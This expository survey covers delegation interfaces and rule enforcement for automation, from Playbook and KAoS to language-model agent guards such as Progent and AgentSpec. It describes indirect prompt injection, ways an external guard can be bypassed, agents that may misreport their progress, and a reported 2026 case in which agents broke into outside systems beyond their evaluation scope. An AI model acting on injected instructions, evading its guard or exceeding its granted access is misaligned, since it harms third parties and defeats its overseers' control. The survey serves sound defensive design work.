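Results depend heavily on what a design is compared with. In the Air Force experiment, performance-based automation reduced the workload people felt compared with a level of automation that never changed. In the process control experiment it looked worse, but there it was compared with a machine that responded to events and one that responded to the operator.

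Spare time probably matters too. An operator who isn't busy can choose a level with little added burden, so, given the trade-off, adaptable automation should do well. Laboratory participants may have more spare time than people in a real emergency. In one of the earlier Air Force experiments, participants reported fairly low workload, and the researchers had to make the tasks harder. If so, experiments overstate how well adaptable automation would work in the busy conditions for which designers invented adaptive automation.

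Which kind of automation does better can also depend on the measure. In the 2012 drone experiment, adaptable automation did better on detecting changes but worse on the speed of image analysis. Not every kind of choice helps, either. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let operators choose how much the automation explained about itself, but this made them no more accurate than a fixed amount did.

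Whoever makes the change, it can hurt performance if it leaves tasks at different levels of automation. Ruff and Calhoun report that participants completed two consecutive tasks faster when both had a similar level of automation than when only one was highly automated. In a harder version of the experiment, mixed levels again led to worse performance on several tasks, and some participants acted on a false belief about what the automation was set to do. Ruff and Calhoun conclude that fine adjustments to individual tasks could cancel out the benefit of the automation, which weakens the case for adjusting permissions one at a time.

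Miller and his co-authors recommended a mixture of adaptable and adaptive automation, according to the National Academies committee. There is too little evidence to set the proportions, but automatic changes probably make most sense in cases like the ground collision system's, where the event is easy to define, the pilot has no time to choose, and doing nothing would be fatal. When people have a few seconds to decide, the software could recommend a change and leave the decision to them. That would keep the system fairly predictable and reduce the work of noticing that they need help.

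## Delegating by calling plays: task models and the Playbook interface

A recommendation saves the operator from having to notice that a change is due, but the operator still has to tell the machine what to do. If giving the instruction takes as long as doing the job, there is little reason to delegate. Miller and Parasuraman wanted to make instructing quick while leaving the choice to the person, which would ease the trade-off between workload and unpredictability. They modeled their delegation interface on the way people delegate to each other. It lets a person give automation goals, plans or limits in as much or as little detail as they want.

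Their version, Playbook, takes its name from the set of rehearsed moves an American football team learns. The quarterback, who directs the attack, calls out a short name, and ten teammates know roughly what to do. Military drones could not be directed this way at the time. Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002), in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*, wrote that each drone flying over Afghanistan reportedly needed four or five controllers, often working with joysticks. A DARPA program aimed to let one person control five or more drones.

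### The task model

A quarterback can be brief because the team already shares a vocabulary. In Playbook, that vocabulary is a task model, which breaks the machines' tasks into smaller ones. The person and the software use the same model, so "ground attack" means the same thing to both.

Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a small model for unmanned combat aircraft. Its top-level task is to perform a mission, which can be a combat air patrol, an air attack or a ground attack. A ground attack must include a flight in, an attack on the target and a flight out. It may also include suppressing the enemy's defenses with artillery support, a decoy or an auxiliary attack. The flight in must start with a takeoff. The aircraft may then assemble in the air, but only before they fly to the objective. The model records which parts a task needs, which are optional, which can replace each other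 and what order they come in.

A play is a named template in this structure. A person who calls a play authorizes the automation to carry out any version of the subtasks under that name. Most templates have blanks, such as a location or a speed, which either the person or the software can fill in.

Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, uses the "Hail Mary", a desperate long pass in football, to show how much a play's name can convey. Many players run as far down the field as they can, and the quarterback throws to one of them. They can do this in many ways, but running with the ball is not a Hail Mary, even if it gains as much ground. The play sets a goal and restricts the ways of reaching it. A captain can call it and leave the rest to the players, tell four of them exactly where to run, or use it as the starting point for something new, such as faking the pass and running instead.

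Designers also have to decide how far to break tasks down. Miller and colleagues use two stopping points. One is the lowest level at which a person would want to give orders, perhaps "move to this position". The other is the lowest level at which the software has to reason, which may involve the flaps and the fuel injectors.

### How the planner completes a plan

A person rarely fills in the whole model, so Playbook has a planner, the Mission Analysis Component, that completes partial plans. It uses the methods in the model to break each remaining task into subtasks until it reaches steps that the flight software can execute. It also tracks limited resources such as fuel and time, and each choice the person makes narrows the choices that remain.

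Suppose an aircraft has fuel for 900 kilometers, and the target and meeting point that the mission leader has chosen require at least 800. The leader could add a detour of 60 kilometers, but not one of 150. The shorter detour leaves only 40 kilometers, so a decoy run that needs 70 is no longer feasible, and the planner can gray it out on the menu. If the leader insists on the decoy run, the planner must report that no plan fits. It can't drop the detour without telling the leader, because it has to follow the leader's instructions or explain why it can't.

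The check covers only what the model contains. If nobody has entered a new anti-aircraft battery, a route past it will look feasible.

Once the plan is complete, software separate from the planner makes small adjustments during the flight. Miller and colleagues often designed the system to require a person to set certain details, such as the target, even where the planner might have been able to choose them. An operator can't delegate those decisions, however busy they are.

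### Five ways of delegating

Miller's *Delegation Architectures* lists five kinds of instruction that a supervisor can give and combine, each of which gives the machine a different duty.

| What the supervisor gives | What the machine must do | Support in Playbook |
|---|---|---|
| A goal: a state of the world to bring about | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it can't | Possible after changes to the task model |
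| A plan: a series of actions | Follow it if possible, whatever the outcome, or report that it can't | Built |
| Prohibitions: actions or states to avoid | Avoid them if possible, and report if it can't | Possible after a smaller change |
| Stipulations: actions or states to include | Include them if possible, and report if it can't | Built |
| Priorities: the value of different outcomes | Get as much value as it can | Not built; a separate system does this |

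A goal and a plan can sound alike but lead to different behavior when something goes wrong. Aircraft ordered to destroy an airfield should try another method if the first fails, while aircraft ordered to fly an airfield attack mission should fly it whether or not it destroys the airfield. Playbook's task model lists actions and leaves their goals implicit, so Miller would have to change it before anyone could delegate a goal. To support prohibitions such as "do not fly through this valley," Playbook would mainly need an addition to the screen and a planner that respects them.

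Miller calls the fifth kind of instruction a "policy", by which he means a scale of values, not an enforced rule. It suits commanders who have to give instructions before they know what will happen. His example is a system that allocates communications capacity on a battlefield. A commander might give all requests for weather information an importance of 0.2, but give 0.8 to those made as part of a reconnaissance task for data sent from one satellite to one division. The software checks the statements in order, usually starting with the most specific, and applies the first that matches, so a request that fits both gets 0.8.

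The commander closest to the work delegates to the machine, but superiors can set their own priorities and decide how much that commander's count. In another of Miller's examples, a commander gives a request a priority of 0.9. The next commander up gives it 0.5 and chooses to overrule the first. The one above gives it 0.7 and chooses to average that with the 0.5, so the request ends up at 0.6.

### One mission at three depths

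Miller's prototype for planning drone missions shows how widely the amount of instruction can vary. When it starts, it offers three plays, including "Airfield Denial".

The quickest option is to call that play and hand it over to the planner. As with human pilots, the play's name alone is not enough. The leader also has to choose a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, usually on a map, before clicking "Finish Plan". The planner chooses everything else, including the aircraft and the route. Miller says five selections can be enough for a workable plan for several aircraft, which fits one for the play and four for the points.

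A leader with more time, or less trust in the planner, can add constraints. They might open the step for flying in, tell the aircraft to disperse instead of flying in formation, limit their altitude at takeoff and pick the aircraft from a list. The leader can stop at any point and let the planner finish. Each added constraint gives the leader more control over the mission but leaves the planner fewer ways to make it work.

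In principle the leader could specify every step. Miller and colleagues imagine a plan that sets the flaps to 3.17 degrees at 27.16 seconds past 13:42. Nobody can know that the aircraft will need this setting until a fraction of a second beforehand, so the plan would be out of date before takeoff. They call such a mission "over-planned" and note that only records of past flights are complete at this level of detail. In practice, a leader who specifies everything goes down only to the lowest level at which a person would want to give orders. The leader then does most of the planning, and the software checks the plan and handles the flying.

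The right depth also depends on who is giving the orders. Miller and colleagues suggest that a lieutenant colonel with many aircraft might work only with the upper levels of the model, while a captain would want to review the details. A pilot in flight has even less time, and might tell an unmanned wingman to "reconnoiter" an area and accept whatever path and speed it chooses.

### The RoboFlag experiments

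Neither Miller's account of the five kinds of instruction nor the 2002 paper reports a test of Playbook with users. The main early evidence comes from *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005). The study used RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag in which one person supervises a team of robots against an opposing team of the same size. Participants had up to eight robots and a simple form of Playbook, and could call plays (automated behaviors) or steer robots manually by setting waypoints.

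In the first experiment, the opponent switched unpredictably between attack and defense. The delegation interface raised the success rate and shortened the missions. In the second experiment, people performed better when they could choose between plays and manual control, although they reported slightly more workload, which fits the trade-off.

The third experiment compared eight interfaces that differed in how general a command could be and in whether a person could assign a play to one robot or several. People did better with the flexible interfaces than with the restricted ones when they controlled four robots, but not when they controlled eight. A computer simulation of the operators' work closely matched the changes in workload from one interface to another.

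The result with eight robots is awkward for Playbook, which was supposed to help one person run a large team. People with eight robots may have had too little time left to use the flexibility, which would fit the worry that operators get too busy to choose a level of automation. The result does not show that plays are useless for large teams, because the comparison was between more and less flexible interfaces, and some of the restricted ones may have offered plays too.

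Parasuraman was cautious about these results. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, called the evidence for delegation preliminary and said researchers still had to find out whether the benefits would hold under high workload and stress. Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007), including Parasuraman, wrote in *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload* that RoboFlag had "partially validated" the concept on a relatively simple task.

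### When no play fits

In a game with few possible moves, designers can write a play for almost everything that matters. Freedy and colleagues wanted a more realistic test. In their design, which the US Army funded, an operator picks a mission template such as reconnaissance or a search for roadside bombs, fills in the required details and leaves the rest to the automation. They planned a scenario where one person would use two ground robots and a helicopter to make a route safe for a convoy. The experimenters would put an obstacle in the road, cut communications or make a robot break down to force the team to replan. They also warned that a delegation interface could make workload uneven and that switching between tasks could take too long.

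Miller and others studied the same problem for the Army in three experiments. They already knew that plays help in the situations they are written for. They wanted to know what happens when no play exists or the available ones fit badly, since people who are used to plays might become complacent, lose their manual skills or call an unsuitable play.

Tyler Shaw and his co-workers reported an experiment in 2010 in which participants controlled three simulated drones and met an unexpected event that the plays did not suit, so they had to handle it manually. People who had the highest-level plays and could also return to manual control performed best overall and reacted to the event fastest. This result is encouraging and agrees with the second RoboFlag experiment on the value of keeping manual control. But an event that plainly needs manual control is probably easier to handle than one for which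 a play looks suitable but is not.

An experiment by Rovira and colleagues, described by Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, is relevant to that harder case. Participants in a battle simulation had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. Some had an aid that only listed the possible pairings with information such as distances. Others had one that ranked all the pairings, gave the top three or gave the single best one. When the aid was right, people decided more accurately, and the single best choice helped most. When it was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with every aid that gave recommendations, but not with the one that only supplied information. The fall was larger when the aid was right 80 percent of the time than when it was right 60 percent of the time, probably because people had learned to rely on the more reliable aid.

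Playbook's planner resembles the aids that gave recommendations because it turns a few selections into a finished plan. The leader's stipulations limit the damage the planner can do, but the leader may not notice a bad choice in the part left open, especially if the planner is usually good.

Later military projects combined plays with other ways of giving orders. Miller, Draper and colleagues (2013), in *Enabling Dynamic Delegation Interactions with Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, aimed to give a pilot in charge of several remotely piloted aircraft all the flexibility of a supervisor with well-trained staff, including the ability to redirect and overrule them. The US Air Force Research Laboratory then led work on IMPACT, a control station prototype described in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (2017). With IMPACT, one operator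 defends a simulated military base using air, ground and sea-surface vehicles. The operator calls high-level plays, while other software recommends courses of action, assigns vehicles and plans routes. IMPACT therefore applies plays to a much more varied set of vehicles than RoboFlag's identical robots, but the software gives so many other kinds of help that it is harder to tell how much the plays contribute.

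### What the task model leaves out

A person can delegate only what the task model can represent. In Miller's prototype, the leader could choose from three missions but could not define new ones, although Miller expected later versions to allow this. Even a large library of plays would not remove the limit, because human teams rely on much more than their plays.

In Miller's football example, the players share a background of goals, rules and priorities, which Miller calls a "backplane", and they check every instruction against it. A captain who calls a Hail Mary therefore doesn't have to tell them not to shoot their opponents, even though shooting them might help the pass succeed and football rule books generally don't mention guns. The backplane also helps when the plan fails. A quarterback who can't throw the pass may run with the ball, because he knows the point was to gain ground.

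Machines have a little of this background. Miller mentions drones that return to a set point when they lose the control signal, and oil refineries with built-in fail-safe behavior. He wants designers to connect such safeguards to the plays, so that the software warns the pilot beforehand if a play will use up the fuel reserve. But he says that encoding a complete and consistent background is very hard.

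This makes it harder to decide who is responsible. Miller describes delegation as a contract: "perform within the space I have delegated to you and I won't blame you." If the machine does something foolish that the play allows, it has acted within the contract, so the fault lies with the person who called the play or with whoever wrote it. The operator may never have known that the play allowed it. Miller accepts that explicit instructions and background assumptions will sometimes interact to produce unexpected results, and that delegation reduces the problem without removing it.

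### Plans that users can edit

In 2013, Miller, Draper and colleagues asked what delegation would look like without human-like "androids" that understand natural language. Language-model agents have since removed much of that limitation, because users can type almost any request, but developers have kept the idea of a partial plan that both the person and the machine can change.

Magentic-UI, a prototype that Microsoft researchers released in 2025, uses a web browser, writes code and works with files. It first proposes a plan as a list of steps. The user can rewrite, add or delete steps before approving the plan, and can step in while the agent works. Users can also save a plan and reuse it, much like a play they have written themselves.

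The developers tested the system on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants that require several steps and tools. Working alone, it solved 30.3 percent of the tasks. With a simulated user who had extra information about the tasks, it solved 51.9 percent, and it asked for help in only a tenth of the tasks. So a little well-informed help at the right moment can make a large difference. But the simulated user was another language model, and the result doesn't show whether busy people would notice a bad step in a plan.

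Feng and Zhang, who also worked on the five-level scale of user roles, built another research prototype, Cocoa, with other researchers to help scientists with their work. The user and the agent write a plan together in a document, assign each step to one of them, and can return to planning after some of the work is done. In a laboratory study with 16 researchers and a field study with 7, users could steer the agent better with Cocoa than with a chat interface, and Cocoa was just as easy to use. The groups were small, and better steering does not guarantee better research. But the finding agrees with RoboFlag and Shaw's experiment, in which people benefited from moving between giving broad instructions and doing the work themselves.

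These language-model agents do not have Playbook's task model. When a leader in Playbook chose a dispersed approach, the term had one definition, and the planner could check the choice against the fuel supply. A step such as "find reliable suppliers" in an agent's plan has no fixed definition, and the agent relies on a language model's prediction to judge whether the step is feasible. Users can ask for far more than they could in Playbook, but they have less assurance that the agent understands the request as they do.

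Miller also assumed that machines do not deliberately mislead their supervisors about whether they are following instructions, "to date at least". Playbook's planner had no way to mislead a supervisor deliberately. A language-model agent writes its own progress reports, so the user has to judge whether they are accurate.

Editing a plan also gives the user less control than it may appear. Deleting the step "email the suppliers" changes what the agent intends to do, but the agent may still have access to the email account. If it later decides it can only finish the job by sending an email, the edited plan will not stop it unless something outside the agent checks the action.

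## Rules enforced outside the agent: policy frameworks from KAoS to language-model agents

Long before language-model agents existed, researchers at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida built KAoS, a framework that governs programs and robots through policies. A policy here is an explicit rule that permits, forbids or requires an action and is enforced outside the agent's own reasoning, unlike Miller's policies, which are scales of values.

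### Control without cooperation

Jung, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *An Ontology-Based Representation for Policy-Governed Adjustable Autonomy*, claim that policies regulate a system's parts "without changing code nor requiring the cooperation of the components being governed". An administrator can add or remove a rule while the system is running, regardless of who wrote the agent, and the agent does not have to know about the rule.

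Other researchers had tried to give agents norms, an approach that Bradshaw, Uszok and colleagues contrast with KAoS in *Representation and Reasoning for DAML-Based Policy and Domain Services*. Designers either fix the norms in advance or let agents adopt them through their own deliberation, and agents that break them face sanctions. This works only if an agent can understand a sanction and wants to avoid it. KAoS is supposed to block forbidden actions even when the agent is badly written or malicious.

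Unlike Playbook's plans, policies limit what an agent does and leave the rest to the agent. Jung and colleagues quote Sheridan's remark that regulators of aviation and nuclear power set very specific constraints but let companies meet them however they choose.

### Four types of rule

KAoS has two types of authorization and two types of obligation.

- Positive authorization: the actor may perform the action.
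- Negative authorization: the actor may not perform it.
- Positive obligation: the actor must perform it, usually when some event triggers the duty.
- Negative obligation: the actor need not perform it, because the rule waives a duty.

KAoS has separate policy types for waiving a duty and banning an action, which are easy to confuse. A waiver is a negative obligation, and a ban is a negative authorization. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has to empty its dust container after every run. If the owner waives this duty, the robot can still empty the container when it is full. If the owner forbids emptying because the noise could wake a baby, the robot has to leave the dust where it is. In terms of the sets of actions described earlier, a waiver makes a required action optional, while a ban removes an action from the permitted set.

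The distinction also determines which rules contradict each other. KAoS checks for actions that are both permitted and forbidden, both required and waived, or both required and forbidden. An action can be both permitted and waived without conflict, since the actor can then choose whether to do it.

Each rule is a sentence with an actor, one of the four constraints, an action and, if needed, attributes of the action such as its place. A rule can also depend on past events or on the current state of the surroundings. The owner of the vacuum cleaner might write these:

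| Rule | Type |
|---|---|
| The robot may vacuum the kitchen and the hall | Positive authorization |
| The robot may not work between midnight and 7 a.m. | Negative authorization |
| The robot may not enter a new room unless a resident has approved it | Negative authorization |
| When the robot reaches a new room, it must ask a resident | Positive obligation |
| While the residents are away, the robot need not report that it has finished | Negative obligation |

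The table uses two rules, a ban and an obligation, for what the owner would describe as one rule, "ask permission before entering a new room". With only the ban, the robot might wait outside the door without telling anyone, and with only the obligation, it could ask and then go in before anyone answered.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose the owner is having a party and adds a rule that lets the robot vacuum the hall at any hour that night. Someone spills popcorn, and at 12:30 a.m. the robot is ready to start vacuuming. *New Developments in Ontology-Based Policy Management*, by Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, describes how KAoS handles such a request.

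1. The robot's software sends a description of the action to the guard, the software that checks requests against the policies in force. The description says who wants to do what, where and when.
2. The guard goes through its policies in order of importance and finds those that cover the action, by comparing each attribute in the request with the range in the rule. Monitors connected to the guard can supply other facts, such as whether anyone is home. In this case the midnight ban and the party rule both apply.
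3. The more important of the two rules decides.
4. The guard looks up any obligations that apply to the robot and lists them by importance. If the action also creates a duty for someone else, KAoS tries to pass it on to them.
5. The answer goes back to the robot's software. A refusal normally names the policy responsible, although a secure system may withhold that information.

The result depends on the order of precedence. KAoS can rank rules by who issued them, how recent or specific they are, or whether they permit or forbid. The robot cleans the hall if newer rules outrank older ones, but stays on its dock if bans outrank permissions. Whoever sets the order of precedence can decide a case without writing any rule about it. KAoS originally ranked rules only by numbers that people assigned. This made checking fast, but people struggled to choose meaningful numbers and keep track of them.

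For cases where no rule applies, administrators choose a default for each domain, a group of agents they govern together. In a "tyrannical" domain, agents may do only what is explicitly authorized, and in a "laissez-faire" domain, they may do anything that no rule forbids.

KAoS also looks for conflicts earlier, when someone writes a rule. If a new rule contradicts an existing one of the same rank, KAoS rejects it and suggests remedies. The administrator can delete one of the rules, change its priority, or have KAoS trim the less important rule until the overlap is gone. Suppose a permission covers rooms R₁ during hours H₁, and a more important ban covers rooms R₂ during hours H₂. The permission that remains has two parts:

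(R₁ without R₂) during H₁

(rooms in both R₁ and R₂) during (H₁ without H₂)

If the permission covers the kitchen, hall and bedroom from 8 a.m. to midnight, and the ban covers the bedroom from 8 p.m. to midnight, the robot may still clean the kitchen and hall for all 16 hours and the bedroom for the first 12. The same calculation works with more than two attributes.

Rules can combine badly without contradicting each other. Jung and colleagues give the example of one rule that forbids the members of a group to communicate with each other and another that forbids them to communicate with outsiders. Together, the rules prevent members from communicating with anyone. The 2004 version of KAoS didn't detect this kind of problem, although its developers hoped a later version would.

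### What the ontology adds and what it costs

KAoS takes its vocabulary from an ontology, a formal list of kinds of things and their relations. It might record that a Pioneer is a kind of robot and that sending a radio message is a kind of communication. A rule about all robots automatically covers every Pioneer, and KAoS can detect that a ban on communicating with one person conflicts with permission to communicate with that person's group. A system that only compared words would miss this. The ontology also lets the editing software offer only choices that make sense for the rule someone is writing, and developers can add new concepts while the system is running.

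Unlike Playbook's task model, the KAoS ontology only has to describe actions that matter for some policy. It therefore takes much less work to build, but somebody still has to decide in advance which actions will matter.

In 2004 the core ontology had more than 100 classes and 60 properties, and developers normally have to extend it for each application. Uszok and colleagues admit that new users can find it daunting to think about policies in terms of ontologies, so their editor shows rules as ordinary English sentences. The ontology's standard language also couldn't express some useful comparisons, such as the one needed to let employees use only their own department's printers, so the developers had to write an extra reasoning program for these.

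Reasoning with an ontology takes time as well. On a computer of the period, loading the core took up to 16 seconds, and adding a policy usually took less than 340 milliseconds. KAoS does this reasoning when rules change, then converts the rules into simple tables that let the guards check a request in a few milliseconds. An administrator usually changes the rules, although a component called Kaa can adjust them by itself.

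Researchers have used KAoS in military information systems, radio control and robotics. In one field exercise, two people and five robots searched a Navy pier for an intruder while policies coordinated their work. The exercise shows that the framework can run outside a laboratory, but Uszok and colleagues do not compare accidents or mission success with and without it.

### The same design for language-model agents

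A developer can instruct a language-model agent never to email strangers, but this works only if the agent complies, and the model may misread the instruction or give it too little weight. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads, a technique called indirect prompt injection, and the model may follow those instead. A guard outside the model checks only what the agent is about to do, so it doesn't have to interpret the text.

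*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places the guard between the agent and its tools. The agent acts on the outside world through tool calls, which are structured requests such as "send email" with a recipient and a text. A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to particular tools with particular values. Progent checks bans before permissions and blocks any call that no rule covers, as in a tyrannical KAoS domain. The agent normally receives an explanation of the refusal so that it can try something else.

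KAoS administrators write the rules, but in Progent a language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent works. Suppose a user asks an agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted on Slack, a workplace messaging service, so the model proposes permission to read mail and post messages. Once the agent has the user's Slack name, the model limits posting to messages sent to that name. If one of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the guard blocks any attempt to follow it, because no rule allows the agent to send email.

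The hidden instruction might also fool the model that writes the rules. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to compare each proposed policy with the current one. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

P′ therefore allows nothing that P did not. Any other change needs approval, either from a person or through a setting the user chose beforehand. Shi and colleagues call this "monotonic confinement", meaning that the agent's permissions can shrink but never grow between approvals.

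The rules in *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) resemble KAoS obligations more closely. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money (the trigger) and the recipient is not a family member (the condition), the user has to confirm the transfer (the response). Other responses are to stop the agent, carry out a specified alternative action, or have the language model reconsider. If no rule is triggered, the agent goes ahead, so AgentSpec's default is laissez-faire.

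### What the tests found

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and ASB, two sets of simulated tasks with planted attacks. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, and ASB has ten kinds of agent. Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec by giving a household robot dangerous instructions, such as pouring water on a laptop, and safe counterparts, such as watering a houseplant.

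| Test | Harm without rules | Harm with rules | Success on legitimate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent on AgentDojo | 39.9% of attacks succeeded | 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent on ASB | 70.3% of attacks succeeded | 3.9% | About the same |
| AgentSpec on the household robot | 0 to 78.57% of dangerous tasks completed, depending on the hazard | 0% for every hazard | Fell from 58.62% to 54.26% |

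AgentSpec therefore stopped the robot from completing about one in 13 of the safe tasks it would otherwise have completed. That loss seems acceptable for preventing fires and electric shocks, but it might not be where the risks are milder. Wang and colleagues also report that AgentSpec caught more than 90 percent of unsafe runs by an agent that writes and executes code, and kept a self-driving system within the law in all eight test scenarios. The checks took a few milliseconds, while the code agent took about 25 seconds for an average task. The researchers wrote the code agent's rules from the test set's descriptions of the risks, so the results show only how well rules work against foreseen dangers.

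Progent's main tests did not measure the effect of monotonic confinement, because Progent automatically approved every request for wider permissions to imitate a careless user. The results instead came from the rules the language model wrote and the guard's strict enforcement of them. When Shi and colleagues kept the first policy fixed, 2.5 percent of attacks succeeded. When a person reviewed the policies, none did, but the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness.

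Only 6 percent of policy updates needed approval, so such a reviewer may have little work. But someone who sees few requests, most of them harmless, may approve a harmful one too.

Having a language model write the rules saves work, since few users would write a policy for every errand, but it also brings the model's mistakes into the rules. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules, and these stopped 87.26 percent of risky code. Some failures came from overly narrow rules, which protected the sensitive files named in the examples but not similar ones. Other rules were too broad, such as one that banned all pouring and would have stopped the robot from watering plants. For the self-driving system, the model's rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios.

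For the household robot, Wang and colleagues report a precision of 95.56 percent and a recall of 70.96 percent. Recall is the share of dangerous cases that the rules caught, so by that figure the rules missed almost three in ten. Elsewhere the paper gives 95.56 percent as the share of risky cases stopped, which conflicts with the reported recall, and the lower number is safer to rely on.

### Permissions that expire

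A guard next to the agent can enforce rules, and so can a service the agent uses, such as a bank or a file store, by demanding a credential before doing anything. Many websites already use OAuth, the standard behind screens that ask whether an app may see your calendar. When the user consents, the app receives a token that specifies what it may do and for how long, so it never needs the user's password.

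*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) extends this arrangement with a delegation token that the user signs. The token identifies the agent as acting on the user's behalf, limits what the agent may do, and can include an expiry time or a way to revoke the token. The service checks it along with separate tokens that identify the user and the agent.

In KAoS's terms this is a positive authorization with a time limit. Unlike an ordinary permission, which lasts until somebody withdraws it, it ends unless somebody renews it. This protects people who forget about their agents, but an agent may also lose its access halfway through a job.

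Expiry helps more when a credential closely fits the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a typical OAuth permission to read files does not specify the purpose, the relevant documents or the permitted recipients, and does not end when the task does. If an agent has such a permission for an hour and finishes in five minutes, it can still read every file for another 55. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement in which a secure store keeps the real credentials and the agent holds only a reference to them. For each request, the store either contacts the service itself or issues a short-lived token for that one call.

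Agents can also pass work to other agents, which OAuth was not designed to handle well, according to *Overlaying Governance* (2026). The usual principle is that each agent may pass on only part of its own authority, so an agent that may read ten files could let a helper read two of them. Under OAuth, only the server that issues tokens can narrow their permissions, and *AIP* (2026) notes that exchanging one token for another leaves no record of the original chain of authority. The protocol it proposes uses signed credentials to preserve that chain.

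Some of these designs have mathematical support. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, tie each agent to a responsible human owner and state a theorem that the agent's authority stays within its time limits. The proof rests on assumptions, including secure cryptography, and doesn't establish what limits owners should choose. One of the paper's examples is a trading agent with a $50,000 limit and a year-long delegation, and that expiry date would do little to contain a mistake made early in the year.

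### Actions that nobody named

A guard's rules cover only the actions that somebody thought of, and its default determines what happens to everything else. AgentSpec's rule against spills stops a robot from pouring onto anything that isn't on a list of objects that can safely get wet. This protects a laptop that nobody mentioned, whereas a list of forbidden objects would leave it unprotected. But the rule also blocks watering a new plant until someone adds the plant to the list.

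Blocking everything a policy doesn't name is safer, but it doesn't help if the permissions it names are too broad. Permission to run any program, for instance, covers almost anything the computer can do. Most of the attacks that got past Progent on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), a review that covers Progent, concludes that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on whether the policies are correct and complete.

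Harm can also come from actions that the rules rightly allow. An agent with permission to book a hotel may choose the wrong one because a planted review praised it. Shi and colleagues treat such attacks as outside Progent's scope and excluded two of them from their AgentDojo tests. Progent also doesn't check what the agent writes to users, so a false report can reach them.

Several permitted actions may add up to something nobody would have permitted, such as reading a confidential file and then posting a message. KAoS partly addresses this with rules that depend on past events. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a newer system, Bounded Agents, that keeps a history of each session and rejects combinations of actions that somebody has thought to prohibit.

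### Whether the guard is really outside

The claim that policies need no cooperation from the agent is strongest for bans, provided that every request has to pass through the guard. KAoS's developers wanted to build this interception into the platform on which agents run, so that it would work with programs not designed for it. In other setups, the application describes its own actions and asks the guard for a decision, so the guard can't stop an action that the application describes wrongly or takes without asking.

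Obligations are harder to enforce from outside than prohibitions. A guard can refuse to let a robot into a bedroom, but it can't make the robot ask at the door. KAoS has a monitor that detects unfulfilled duties and notifies the people responsible, but only after the failure. The surrounding system can sometimes perform the duty itself, for example by writing a log entry, without the agent's cooperation. By contrast, AgentSpec's option of having the model reconsider returns the decision to the agent that the rule was supposed to control.

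Progent has the same problem with interception. In one mode, it runs as a separate program between an existing agent and its tools, so users don't have to change the agent. But this mode doesn't cover tools built into the agent, because calls to them never reach the separate program. The other mode covers them, but a developer has to add Progent's code to the agent's software. The guard then runs outside the language model but inside the agent's program, so it would offer little protection against an agent that could edit that program.

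In July and August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that some of their agents had gone beyond the scope of security evaluations and broken into outside organizations' systems. The software around the agents did not enforce whatever limits the evaluators had intended.

A credential that the service itself checks is harder to evade than a guard inside the agent's software, because the agent's developer doesn't run the service. But credentials protect only services that require them, and checking one doesn't establish whether a permitted request serves the user's purpose.

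Even a guard that works perfectly enforces somebody's earlier judgment. In KAoS that judgment comes from the administrator who wrote and ranked the rules, while in Progent it comes largely from a language model, unless a person reviews what the model writes. People keep more authority when they review the rules, but only if they are available and understand the request. If the vacuum cleaner reaches a new room while everyone is asleep, the guard can keep it outside, but nobody will answer the request for permission.

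## Passing a decision back and forth when the human may not answer

Many decisions can't wait until a human answers. A cleaning robot does little harm by waiting outside a bedroom until somebody wakes up. But if a software assistant asks its user whether she is coming to a meeting and she doesn't answer, her colleagues sit in the meeting room while the assistant waits. Its designers therefore have to decide when it should ask and what it should do if no answer comes.

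### Rules for a single handover

Researchers in the 1990s mostly worked on when an agent should ask a person for a decision. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes four kinds of rule that earlier researchers used for transfer of control, which means handing a particular decision from agent to person or back.

- Expected utility: the agent hands over a decision if the average result, weighted by probability, is better than when it decides alone.
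- Uncertainty: the agent hands over whenever it is too unsure.
- Possible harm: the agent hands over if a mistake could do serious damage.
- Lack of capability: the agent hands over what it is unable to decide.

These rules can lead to different decisions. An agent that can't tell which of two sandwiches its user would prefer has to ask under the uncertainty rule but not under the harm rule, because choosing the wrong one would do little harm.

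LookOut, a prototype by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz that helped people manage their calendars, used expected utility to decide when to help. It estimated the probability that the user wanted its help with an appointment, then acted if the probability was high, asked the user if it was in between, and did nothing if it was low.

Scerri and colleagues call all these rules one-shot because the agent chooses only once, either to hand the decision over and wait or to decide by itself. LookOut could rely on a prompt answer because its user was sitting at the computer, but someone who is driving may not answer for an hour. The rules also account only for the agent and its user, although in a team a late decision delays other people.

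### What went wrong in Electric Elves

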